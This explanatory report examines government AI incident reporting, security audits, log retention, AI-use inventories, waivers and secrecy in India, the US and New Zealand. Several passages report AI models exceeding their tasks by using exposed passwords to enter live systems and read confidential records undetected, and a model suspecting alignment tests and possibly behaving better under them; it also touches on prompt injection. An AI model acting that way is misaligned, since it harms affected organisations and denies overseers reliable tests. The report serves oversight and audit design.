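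Several governments protect organisations that report. Under NIS2, the act of notifying must not increase an organisation's liability. CIRCIA stops US regulators from basing an enforcement action on information they obtained solely through a report to CISA. China's measures allow officials to reduce or waive punishment for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported as required. CERT-In has similarly promised to punish only deliberate failures, but it made that promise in a FAQ, which is easier to withdraw than a statute.

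Giving complete protection to those who report incidents would be a mistake. A ministry that left an administrator's password in a public file for a year should not escape criticism by promptly reporting the resulting leak. The protection should cover only the report itself, so that investigators can still act on evidence they find elsewhere. People who knowingly hide an incident should still face a penalty. Otherwise, an official who expects embarrassment would still have a reason to stay silent.

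### Organisations that did not know

If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when someone notices it, the deadline has no effect until then. On 15 October 2026 CERT-In issued an advisory about AI agents that had accessed Indian systems without permission. AI companies had told the agency that their models, during research and testing, had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks.

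According to CERT-In, none of the organisations in the disclosed cases detected the access, and every case came to light because the AI company found it in an internal review. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) also reports that none of them detected it. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports only that most of the companies did not know their networks had been breached.

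CERT-In does not give the number of organisations. The cases are not a random sample, because they include only incidents that an AI company found and chose to disclose. Incidents that neither the company nor the affected organisation noticed are missing, so the sample cannot show how many AI break-ins Indian organisations fail to detect.

The models' access went unnoticed partly because they used passwords and connection settings that organisations had exposed in configuration files and public code repositories, and through overly broad cloud permissions. Rajesh Chhabra of the security company Acronis told Business Standard that such access can happen without setting off any alarm. He sells security products, but the ministry would also find it hard to notice if its agent used an administrator's password it had found in an old script. An executive at Trellix, another security company, suggested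 that buyers of AI defences ask for evidence that the product can detect the misuse of a valid credential.

For these organisations, the six-hour reporting period began only when somebody told them about the incident. CERT-In described the AI companies' disclosures as voluntary, although its FAQ applies the reporting duty to any organisation that notices an incident. If a foreign company has no duty to report that its model broke into an Indian network, India depends on the company's goodwill for its best information about such cases. CERT-In could clarify whether the Directions apply to these companies.

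The advisory also describes criminals who used freely available AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money. The tools cut the time from first break-in to final damage from days to a few hours. A victim that reports six hours after noticing an attack may therefore report after the damage is complete. The report can still prevent a second attack, because victims that fixed only part of the weakness were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

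Speed matters most to the organisations that the attackers have not reached yet. Imagine a criminal group that uses the same method against 20 ministries, one every ten hours. The first victim notices at once, and CERT-In needs six hours to turn its report into a warning that stops the method:

| First victim's delay in noticing | Time taken to report | Ministries attacked before the warning |
|---|---|---|
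| None | 6 hours | 2 |
| None | 72 hours | 8 |
| 30 days | 6 hours | 20 |
| 30 days | 72 hours | 20 |

The shorter deadline protects six ministries if the first victim notices the attack immediately. If the victim takes a month to notice, the attackers would reach all 20 under either deadline. They would also reach all 20 if the victim reported promptly but CERT-In took ten days on analysis.

### Who reads the reports

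CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025, or about 8,000 a day, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. It also issued 1,530 alerts, 390 notes about software vulnerabilities and 65 advisories that year. With so many incidents, people cannot read a detailed report on each one. Software can group similar events, but staff could easily miss a short report about an AI agent's unusual behaviour, especially if it fits no existing category.

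From 2022, the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, in which officials and private experts investigated a few serious breaches in depth and recommended changes. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* describes a direct path from the board to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the President. The board could not force anyone to give evidence, and some members worked for companies with an interest in its conclusions. It never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, the break-in at federal agencies that prompted its creation.

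Its best-known report, published in 2024, examined a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did, because it had extra logs and its staff had written a rule to search them for unusual access. The report traced a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate, conclusions that an incident form filed within six or 72 hours could not have supported. Microsoft's president then told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the report raised.

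In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The acting secretary's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The board had recently begun investigating the hacking of nine US telecommunications companies by the group Salt Typhoon, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May 2025 a group of senators asked the department to re-establish the board (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). No successor appears to have published a review of the hacking.

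US federal agencies still have to report incidents within an hour, and CISA can still analyse what they send. But the US no longer has an outside board that could publicly explain a major failure, including one by CISA or a large supplier. India has no equivalent board, and the ombudsman that Raju and Ravindran propose would mainly classify and store AI incidents.

A ministry would at least benefit from a prompt answer to its own report. NIS2 requires the national authority or response team to reply to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible. The reply must include initial feedback and, if the organisation asks for it, practical advice. CERT-In's FAQ describes similar help, but the Directions set no deadline for CERT-In to provide it.

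## Security audits, logs and public lists of AI uses

Incident reports describe only what somebody has noticed. To find the rest, a government has to look for it, and it can do so in four ways:

- A compliance audit checks whether the required documents and safeguards exist.
- A technical test is an attempt to break the system.
- A log review reconstructs what the system did.
- A public inventory lets people outside the organisation know that the system exists.

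An official who says a system "passed its audit" may mean only that its paperwork is complete. CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) distinguishes between several types of assessment. In a compliance audit, the auditor compares an organisation's security practices with standards, regulations and policies. In a penetration test, testers try to exploit weaknesses, and in a red team assessment they imitate a real attacker.

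The difference matters for the ministry's agent. Suppose again that the agent finds an administrator's password in an old script and uses it to log in to the payroll server:

| Check | What it could reveal | Why it might miss the login |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Whether the ministry has a written list of the accounts the agent may use | The list is correct, but the agent uses another account |
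| Technical test | Whether the agent uses a password that a tester leaves in a script | The tester tries other tricks, or the agent behaves better during the test |
| Log review | An administrator's account logging in from the agent's machine | Nobody compares accounts with machines, or the log no longer exists |
| Public inventory | That the ministry runs an AI agent on its network | An entry does not cover individual logins |

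The ministry could honestly pass a compliance audit while the agent logged in to the payroll server every night.

### CERT-In's four risk tiers

In October 2026 the Indian government was planning a cyber audit after a cluster of security breaches, according to Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026). CERT-In issued its AI security audit guidelines two weeks later, on 4 November. They classify every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk.

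Aryan reports that the tier depends on factors including severity, independence, the data affected and whether anyone can reverse the damage. A new system has had no incidents, so its owner has to judge severity by what could plausibly go wrong.

A system's tier most likely determines how deep, frequent and independent its audits should be, as well as the documentation, human oversight and monitoring it needs. Aryan's article describes the tier as depending on the audit, but that would let a ministry lower its agent's official risk by auditing it less often. A colleague from another team might check a low-risk system, while an outside firm with access to the agent's settings and logs would test a critical one.

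According to Hindustan Times, CERT-In applies the same requirements to high-risk and critical systems whatever the size of the organisation, with no exemption for start-ups. This helps ministries that buy these systems from start-ups, because a supplier cannot cite its small size to get a lighter audit.

The ministry's agent would fare differently depending on which powers it has:

| Factor | If the agent only ranks alerts | If it also disconnects laptops and exposed servers |
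|---|---|---|
| Severity | A wrongly closed alert could let an intruder cross the whole network | The same, and an attacker could trick the agent into switching off a public service |
| Independence | Nobody looks at most of the alerts it closes | It acts without approval under the officer's signed rule |
| Data | Logs with coded staff names and fragments of confidential papers | The same |
| Reversal | Nobody can recall files that an intruder has copied | Staff can reconnect a laptop in a minute, but cannot undo a missed payment deadline |

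"High" looks like the right tier for the agent as the ministry has set it up. "Critical" could be justified if the servers it may take offline include those that host the benefits website. The ministry's limits on the agent, such as the cap of five laptops an hour, support "moderate", but they don't stop it from wrongly closing alerts. Taking away its power to disconnect machines might not lower the tier, because it could still wrongly close alerts.

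Ministries that classify their own systems have a reason to choose a low tier, because it brings a lighter audit. An outside auditor should therefore check the classification first.

### Nine domains for every system

An audit at any tier should cover nine domains. Those Aryan names include governance and accountability, the data lifecycle, data quality and privacy, model risk management, bias and fairness, and explainability.

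An auditor could ask fairly concrete questions about the agent in each of these areas. Under governance, the auditor could ask whether the duty analyst can stop the agent at night; under the data lifecycle, how long the supplier keeps the logs that the agent reads; and under model risk, who tests the agent when the supplier updates its model. To test for bias, the auditor could check whether the agent consistently ranks one type of server's alerts too low. To test explainability, the auditor could compare 50 of the agent's explanations with the original log entries.

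CERT-In also wants training data, configurations, prompts and system changes to be "traced and independently verified throughout the AI lifecycle". The ministry can do this for its own prompts and settings by keeping every version. It probably cannot do so for a commercial model's training data, because suppliers rarely disclose it. An auditor would have to mark that item as failed or accept the supplier's word.

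### Which audits a ministry has to have

CERT-In's July 2025 audit policy is much firmer than the 2026 guidelines, which specify no legal basis, starting date or penalty. The 2025 policy cites section 70B of the Information Technology Act and a 2013 rule that gives CERT-In a role in security audits. It states that it binds approved auditors and "auditee entities covered under the relevant provisions". It also calls for a comprehensive audit of organisations' IT systems at least once a year.

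Even so, a ministry that skipped its annual audit might not face a penalty. The 2025 policy mentions the criminal penalty for disobeying a CERT-In direction, but the policy is labelled a set of guidelines. CERT-In has more power over the auditors, because it decides which of them are on its approved list.

The 2025 policy already included audits of AI systems, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. An auditor could therefore examine the ministry's agent as part of the ordinary annual audit, using the 2026 guidelines as a more detailed checklist. The ministry could not easily argue that AI was outside the audit's scope.

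The 2025 policy's rule for rating weaknesses fits AI agents poorly. Auditors must rate each weakness on two scales. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives its severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gives the probability that attackers will exploit it, from 0 to 1. The second system covers only published software flaws with an official identification number. If the ministry's agent follows an instruction that someone typed into a username box, that weakness has no identification number and so no probability score. An auditor who sorts findings by probability could easily put it at the bottom of the list.

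### 180 days of logs

Under the 2026 guidelines, organisations that conduct AI security audits must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all parts of an AI system. This requirement has firmer legal backing than most of the document, because CERT-In's binding 2022 Directions already require government organisations to keep logs of all their IT systems for a rolling 180 days. It is less clear whether those logs include an AI agent's prompts and intermediate steps. The Directions predate the widespread use of AI agents, and a ministry could comply with a narrow reading by keeping only server and firewall records.

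For the agent, a useful log would record:

- the text that the agent read, including any planted instructions
- the version of the model and the settings in force
- each action, with the account that the agent used
- each approval or refusal, with the name of the analyst

An agent's own explanation of an action is worth keeping, but it is weaker evidence than the action itself. The log should be stored on a machine where the agent cannot change or delete anything.

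Accurate clocks matter because investigators often need to know which event happened first. Suppose an AI agent disconnects a server at 2:14:05 a.m., and an analyst approves the action 35 seconds later, after seeing that it was already done. If the approval system's clock is a minute slow, it records the approval at 2:13:40, before the disconnection. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the analyst had approved the action in advance.

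The 180-day retention period is too short for some of the most important incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic found that one of its models had broken into a live system in January, at least 182 days earlier. The company could not have found the break-in if it had deleted its records after 180 days. The UK Electoral Commission discovered its intruders after 14 months, and logs kept for 180 days would have covered less than half of that time.

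An annual audit has a similar problem if logs are kept for 180 days, because the auditor can see only about half of what the agent did that year. If a fault began at a random time during the year and nobody noticed it, the log of its first day will be gone by the audit in about half of cases.

The United States set a longer period in August 2021, when OMB told federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 12 months where staff could search them quickly, and for another 18 months in slower storage. GAO reported in December 2023 that only three of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reached the required level of logging by the August 2023 deadline. The others cited staff shortages, technical problems and other obstacles.

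The agent's records should be easy to store. If each of its 1,000 daily alerts produces 100 kilobytes of records, 180 days of records take up 18 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and 30 months take up about 91 gigabytes. Theft is a bigger problem than storage, because the records contain fragments of confidential papers and keeping them longer leaves more for an intruder to steal. The ministry could keep the agent's actions and approvals for 30 months but delete the text it read after 180 days. Investigators of an old incident would then know what the agent did, but might not be able to tell whether a planted instruction was the cause.

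### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

These checks cannot begin until somebody knows that an AI system exists, which is one reason US agencies must compile a yearly inventory. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small companies with loans and advice, did not meet this requirement for years.

GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reports that SBA published no inventory of its AI uses for 2021 to 2024, although a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law required one. The agency had used machine learning since 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loans, but officials said they had believed there was nothing to report. They had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer, so they missed a system running elsewhere in the agency.

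In 2024 the Small Business Administration (SBA) had an internal list of 21 AI uses. It said on its website that it would publish a version by December, but it never did. Officials could not explain why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. SBA published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, about two months late, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The inventory listed seven uses, all at an early stage.

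SBA accepted GAO's recommendation that it write down who compiles the inventory and how. The House Small Business Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require SBA to report to Congress every year on its use of AI, FedScoop reported in May. Another bill, the *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would make GAO's recommendation a legal requirement.

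Inventories published on time can still be inaccurate. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a GAO report, found that only five of 20 agencies' inventories had complete information for every use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including 15 recommendations that an agency correct its inventory.

Agencies have been slow to act on GAO's 35 recommendations. They had carried out four by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and GAO's page for the original report still showed four closed and 31 open in April 2026. The open ones included all 15 recommendations about inventories.

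That count probably makes the agencies look worse than they are. The comments beside each recommendation on GAO's page date from 2024, and agencies have since published new inventories under new instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory, but GAO kept the recommendation open because the agency did not provide a copy. Another recommendation is for USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the administration dismantled in 2025. An open recommendation means GAO has not confirmed a correction, though the agency may have made one.

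Inventories also become harder to check as they grow. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop. The lists are also updated only once a year, so if an agency connects an AI agent to its network in February, the public may not learn of it until the following January. While GAO was choosing AI purchases to examine for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an agency's leaders told it about a use that was not in the public inventory, possibly because the use was recent.

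India does not appear to have a comparable requirement for ministries to publish their AI uses. The ministry could still keep an internal list and check it against records such as purchases, credentials issued to software, and network traffic to AI companies, which don't depend on anyone's memory. SBA officials would probably have found their fraud system by looking through the contracts.

### A certificate for last year's model

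Under CERT-In's 2025 audit policy in India, an audit assesses a system at a single point in time, and nobody should change the code after the auditor certifies it, according to Mondaq's *What Do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 Mean For Your Business?*. This condition is hard to reconcile with CERT-In's own advice to patch some flaws within 12 hours.

Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* explains that major changes, such as a move to new technology, must trigger another audit. It is debatable whether a new version of the agent's model is a major change, since the supplier may replace the model while the ministry's code stays the same. If the supplier does this every two months, an annual audit covers one version in six.

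JSA notes that CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint encourages continuous audits. A full audit every two months would be expensive, but the ministry could keep a fixed set of 200 old alerts with known answers and run the agent on them after each update. This would catch many changes in the agent's rankings, but not a new tendency to use stray passwords unless the set tested for it.

### Who pays the auditor

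In India, auditors work under a commercial contract with the organisation they audit. *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines* (Das, 2025) says the organisation also chooses its auditor and may replace one it has doubts about. A ministry needs this power to remove incompetent auditors but could also use it to remove strict ones. The two- to three-year contracts that Das describes for critical applications give the auditor some protection.

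CERT-In's policy requires auditors to disclose other conflicts of interest, such as auditing safeguards they installed or repairing faults they find. But a firm with no other tie to the ministry still has a reason to please it, because the firm may want another contract.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

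The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about an AI agent. Still, CERT-In could copy most of the scheme, since it already has a list of approved auditors. It could assign them to ministries at random and send a second auditor to a few systems each year.

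### A model that suspects a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, a difficulty that auditors of ordinary software do not have. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

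This makes good test results harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. Suppose that when the ministry's agent finds a stray password, it uses it 20% of the time if it does not suspect a test, and never if it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of tests and 10% of live work, it will use the password in 0.8% of tests and 18% of live cases. An auditor who saw only the tests would underestimate the problem by a factor of more than 20.

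The figures for live work are invented, and different ones could change the conclusion. If the agent were as suspicious during live work as during the test, the test would be a fair guide to its behaviour. Auditors therefore need to know both how often a model correctly suspects a test and how often it suspects one during live work.

The ministry can avoid some of these problems by testing the agent during its normal work. Its security team could leave a false password in a real script on the network, one that opens nothing but sets off an alarm when someone tries it. The agent would have few clues that the password was a test, and the alarm would also catch a human intruder. The team would have to tell the duty analyst about the test in advance.

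Even an honestly run test may include too few attempts. If a tester makes 100 attempts to mislead the agent and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Whether audits lead to fewer breaches

There is little research on whether cybersecurity audits improve security, and most of it concerns companies. Sergeja Slapničar, Tina Vuko, Marko Čular and Matej Drašček (2022) surveyed internal auditors and scored how thoroughly their organisations audited cybersecurity. Organisations with higher scores had more mature cyber risk management but were not less likely to suffer a successful attack. The survey relied on auditors' own accounts. Organisations that expect more attacks may also audit more, which could hide a real benefit.

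Audits may help organisations notice problems. Paul Steinbart, Robyn Raschke, Graham Gal and William Dilla (2018) found that organisations whose internal auditors and security staff worked well together detected more security incidents and reported more weaknesses, and these higher counts are probably a good sign.

Better evidence shows that telling people about a specific flaw speeds up repair. After researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for systems that still had it. They warned a randomly chosen half of the operators first. Over the next eight days, about 40% of the warned operators began to repair their systems, compared with 27% of the others. Because the choice was random, the warning very probably caused the difference. But most of the warned operators had not acted by then,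 and the scan was a narrow technical test rather than an audit.

The nearest evidence for public bodies comes from US federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security was regularly scanning the agencies' internet-facing systems when, in 2015, it ordered them to repair critical flaws within 30 days. By 2019 it reported a substantial fall in the number of critical flaws older than 30 days. The department was assessing its own programme and had no comparison group. The improvement also followed a binding order with a deadline, so scanning alone might have achieved less.

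Government audits can change behaviour when officials expect consequences. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) studied Brazil's random audits of municipal spending and estimated that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%, mainly because officials feared punishment. Fear of punishment is less effective against flaws that nobody knows about.

This evidence favours frequent technical tests with a repair deadline over a longer annual checklist for the ministry. CERT-In's 2025 policy provides for a closure report, which confirms that the organisation has dealt with every finding. The ministry could record when each flaw was found and repaired, and have the auditor repeat the original attack before signing the report.

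## Exemptions, waivers and secrecy

The auditor's closure report may be the best evidence that the ministry's agent is safe, but the ministry will probably refuse to publish it. Many of the most sensitive government uses of AI are even harder to check, because the published rules do not apply to them.

A use of AI can escape the rules, or the public's view, in three ways:

- The use is outside the rule's scope, so nobody has to apply the safeguard or explain why it is missing.
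- An official waives the safeguard and records a reason.
- The agency applies the safeguard but keeps the results secret.

Suppose a rule requires a ministry to test its AI agent before using it. If the rule exempts classified networks and the agent runs on one, the ministry may never test it. If an officer waives the test, there is at least a signed record to question later. If the ministry runs the test and keeps the results secret, the network may be well protected, but outsiders cannot tell it from an untested one.

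### What the rules leave out

OMB's memo M-25-21 does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system. US law defines these as systems that are involved in intelligence, military command, weapons or national security cryptology, are critical to military or intelligence missions, or hold classified information. The memo could therefore require all its safeguards for high-impact AI when an agent sorts alerts on a department's ordinary network, but none when the same agent runs on its classified network, where a mistake might do more harm.

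Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the minimum practices, even to their ordinary systems. The Defense Department must apply them to its ordinary systems, but it is exempt from the yearly inventory of AI uses. If it used AI to screen applicants for office jobs, the minimum practices could apply even though the system was not on any public list.

The inventory exemption also limits what auditors can tell the public. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. GAO interviewed Defense Department officials for the report but left the department out of the count because of its exemption. The 2020 executive order that created the inventories also limits them to unclassified and nonsensitive uses.

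The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence service and a tax office use the same document tool, the Act still applies to the tax office's use.

India has no AI law that could exempt security agencies, so the important exemption there concerns access to information. In November 2023 the central government added CERT-In to the Second Schedule of the Right to Information Act, which lists intelligence and security organisations exempt from most information requests. The exemption does not cover information about allegations of corruption or human rights violations.

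The exemption covers CERT-In and the information it gives to the government, but apparently not a ministry's own copy of an incident report. If someone requested that copy, the ministry could refuse only on one of the Act's ordinary grounds, such as the security of the state. It could still release the report if the public interest outweighed the harm.

### US rules for national security systems

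Two presidential memoranda from June 2026 are now the main public US rules for these systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, deals with AI. It gave OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems across government, 90 days to issue an AI governance policy. The policy should be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

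The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no such policy appears to be public as of early December. A classified annex was due by the same date. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials are late with the policy or have issued it privately.

The White House wants AI to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, but the published text does not require a person to approve an AI system's action before it takes effect.

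NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that military missions depend on. A supplier's emergency stop, like the one the ministry might want in its contract, would have to meet that condition. The duty analyst's call could count as approval if the contract allowed it.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but the phrase appears nowhere else in the text, so the definition creates no duty to report incidents. The reporting duty comes from the second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers cybersecurity in general. It gave the director of the National Security Agency 60 days to recommend new reporting standards, including thresholds for which incidents agencies must report. The committee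 then had 60 days to adopt them, and agencies have another 60 to update their procedures. If everyone took the full time, agencies would have until 9 December.

The new thresholds will determine whether an AI agent's mistake is reportable when no attacker is involved. Reports will go to the National Security Agency's director or to one of three senior information officers, and the memorandum does not require them to be published. Agencies must also keep a yearly inventory of their national security systems, but it need only give the number of systems, without showing which use AI.

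A Pentagon instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September, contains the clearest public requirement for human approval. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Development teams must record which models and versions they used, and staff may not enter non-public code into unapproved AI tools.

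Under that instruction, an administrator would have to approve a patch that the ministry's agent wrote for a login system. The instruction would not clearly cover the agent disconnecting a laptop, because that changes no code. The Pentagon's better-known directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it would not cover the disconnection because its 2023 version excludes cyberspace capabilities. NSPM-11 ordered an update to that directive, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

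Critics say the June memorandum on AI removed more than it added. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the US privacy group EPIC, points out that the 2024 memorandum that the June one replaced came with a framework that prohibited certain uses and set out concrete steps to protect people's rights. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the 2024 memorandum outdated and says it burdened AI adoption.

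The old framework gave the public specific limits to judge agencies by, though it may well have slowed those agencies down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* credits the new memorandum with a precise standard for testing. But it notes that testing has moved from a civilian standards body into the national security agencies, and that nobody has settled whether AI companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on use.

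### Waivers at the April 2026 deadline

For AI that M-25-21 does cover, a Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard only after finding, in a written assessment of the particular system, that following the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary, but only "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy", so a waiver can also be kept from the public.

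Agencies have interpreted the waiver power differently. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, includes a model justification that agencies can adapt. A template saves time and makes officials less likely to forget a required element, but it also makes it easier to submit a justification with little detail about the system.

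No government-wide count of waivers for the 3 April 2026 deadline appears to be public. The best available evidence is FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, which contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in every compliance field; retired four other uses or returned them to an earlier stage |
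| Labor | 1 | Said that all safeguards were in place |
| NASA | 1 | Had not finished its monitoring procedures or completed an independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Gave no information about an appeal process for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement; relabelled another system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None deployed, after relabelling 2 | Said that two Microsoft Copilot tools were not high-impact |
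| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Unknown | Had posted no updated inventory |

At least four uses at three agencies therefore had a missing or undocumented safeguard. The true number could be much higher, since five large departments had published nothing new. One of them, Homeland Security, uses a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement operations.

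FedScoop named one waiver, which the Energy Department used to skip independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it apparently did not need a waiver. Most agencies did not mention waivers, but this does not show that they had none, because OMB requires agencies without waivers to say so publicly.

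FedScoop reported no extensions either. The previous administration's memorandum let agencies ask OMB for more time, but the current one has no such procedure in its section on high-impact AI.

A low number of waivers may mean that agencies complied, or that they avoided the required practices in easier ways. Relabelling a system exempts it from all seven practices at once, and a pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it. Some relabelling is justified. An office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision, so the Energy Department may be right about Copilot. A compliance check would still need to count relabelled systems and pilots as well as waivers.

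NASA's entry also shows how a published inventory lets reporters check an agency's claims. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but the inventory showed that two of those safeguards were unfinished.

### New Zealand's withheld risk assessments

In October 2025 someone asked New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation which AI tools its staff could use, under what conditions and with how many paid licences. The person also requested the completed cloud risk and privacy impact assessments for each tool. In its reply of 14 November (*Official information request*, 2025), the ministry named five tools, said it held 109 paid Copilot licences and released its AI policy, but withheld all the assessments.

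The reply said that the assessments contained "sensitive information about security measures and possible weaknesses" and that sharing them could expose the ministry's systems to attack. The legal ground for withholding them was section 9(2)(k) of the Official Information Act, which protects against the use of official information for improper gain or advantage. Officials relying on this ground must weigh the public interest in release, but the reply said only that the official had considered that interest and did not think it outweighed the reasons for withholding.

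Under the released policy, staff may give non-public information only to Microsoft's Copilot, which runs within the ministry's own protected account. No AI system may make a business decision, and a firewall blocks some products, such as DeepSeek, until they pass a risk assessment.

Outsiders can also find problems in the policy. It lets staff use Perplexity and Adobe Express, but neither is among the five approved tools in the covering letter. Two of its rules also conflict, because one lets staff use Copilot to summarise internal documents and the other bars them from putting anything but publicly discoverable information into AI systems.

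The policy also says that the risks are acceptable if staff follow its rules. The reasons are presumably in the assessments, so the public cannot judge whether this conclusion is sound.

### Testing the case for secrecy

To justify withholding the assessments in full, the Ministry for Regulation would need five things to be true:

1. The documents describe weaknesses in enough detail to help an attacker.
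2. Attackers could not easily learn the same things elsewhere.
3. The weaknesses will last long enough for someone to exploit them.
4. Nothing useful would remain if officials removed the sensitive passages.
5. The harm from release outweighs the public interest.

The first reason is plausible for a cloud risk assessment, which usually lists security controls and their gaps. It is less convincing for a privacy impact assessment, which mainly describes what personal information a tool handles and why, but the ministry gave the same reason for withholding both.

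Official judgments about secrecy are not always reliable. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction". This is a reason to have someone else check such judgments, though it does not show that any particular document is harmless.

The second premise is partly true. Anyone can buy the same chatbots and look for flaws in them, and researchers have published many. But the ministry's own settings are not public, and an attacker would find them useful.

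The third premise has more support for AI than for ordinary software. Software makers can usually repair an ordinary flaw, and security researchers often publish details about 90 days after telling the maker. But no patch reliably stops prompt injection, so a planted sentence that misleads an AI agent today may still work next year. A ministry may therefore have good reason to keep it secret longer than it would an ordinary flaw.

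The fourth premise is the weakest. New Zealand's law lets agencies delete sensitive passages and release the rest, but the reply does not mention any attempt to do so. The ministry could probably have released the date of each assessment, the author's position and the types of risk considered without helping anyone break in.

Attackers can combine harmless details, as officials might point out. A list of tools, a supplier's name and an approval date could together help someone write a convincing fake email to the IT team. But the ministry had already disclosed its tools, suppliers and some approval dates, so it evidently did not consider this risk decisive.

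The fifth premise depends on the other four, and the reply contains too little reasoning to test it. The requester could ask the Ombudsman, an independent official, to review the decision.

It makes more sense to judge secrecy item by item than document by document. For the ministry's AI agent, the result might be:

| Information | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's existence and tasks, and the accountable officer | Now | Attackers learn little, and the public knows whom to ask |
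| Whether an outsider has tested the agent, and how many faults remain open | Now | The number shows whether repairs are happening without revealing where the faults are |
| The share of planted errors that analysts catch | After a year | A low current figure would invite attacks |
| The limit of five laptops an hour | After the ministry changes it | An attacker could plan around it |
| Unrepaired faults and the list of servers the agent may switch off | After repair or replacement | Attackers could use them directly |

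### Who can check what the public cannot see

Inspectors general, who investigate US agencies from within, can read classified material and publish an edited report. In June 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that military organisations and contractors had not consistently protected the data behind their AI projects. The faults included weak passwords and a failure to check networks for unusual activity. The public learned about a serious problem from these general findings, which did not identify a specific machine to attack.

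Inspectors general are useful only if they can criticise their agencies safely. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Auditors with security clearances are a second check. GAO reported in 2022 that the Defense Department had identified at least 685 AI projects but lacked a complete plan for compiling its internal inventory. This finding was about record-keeping, not whether the systems worked safely.

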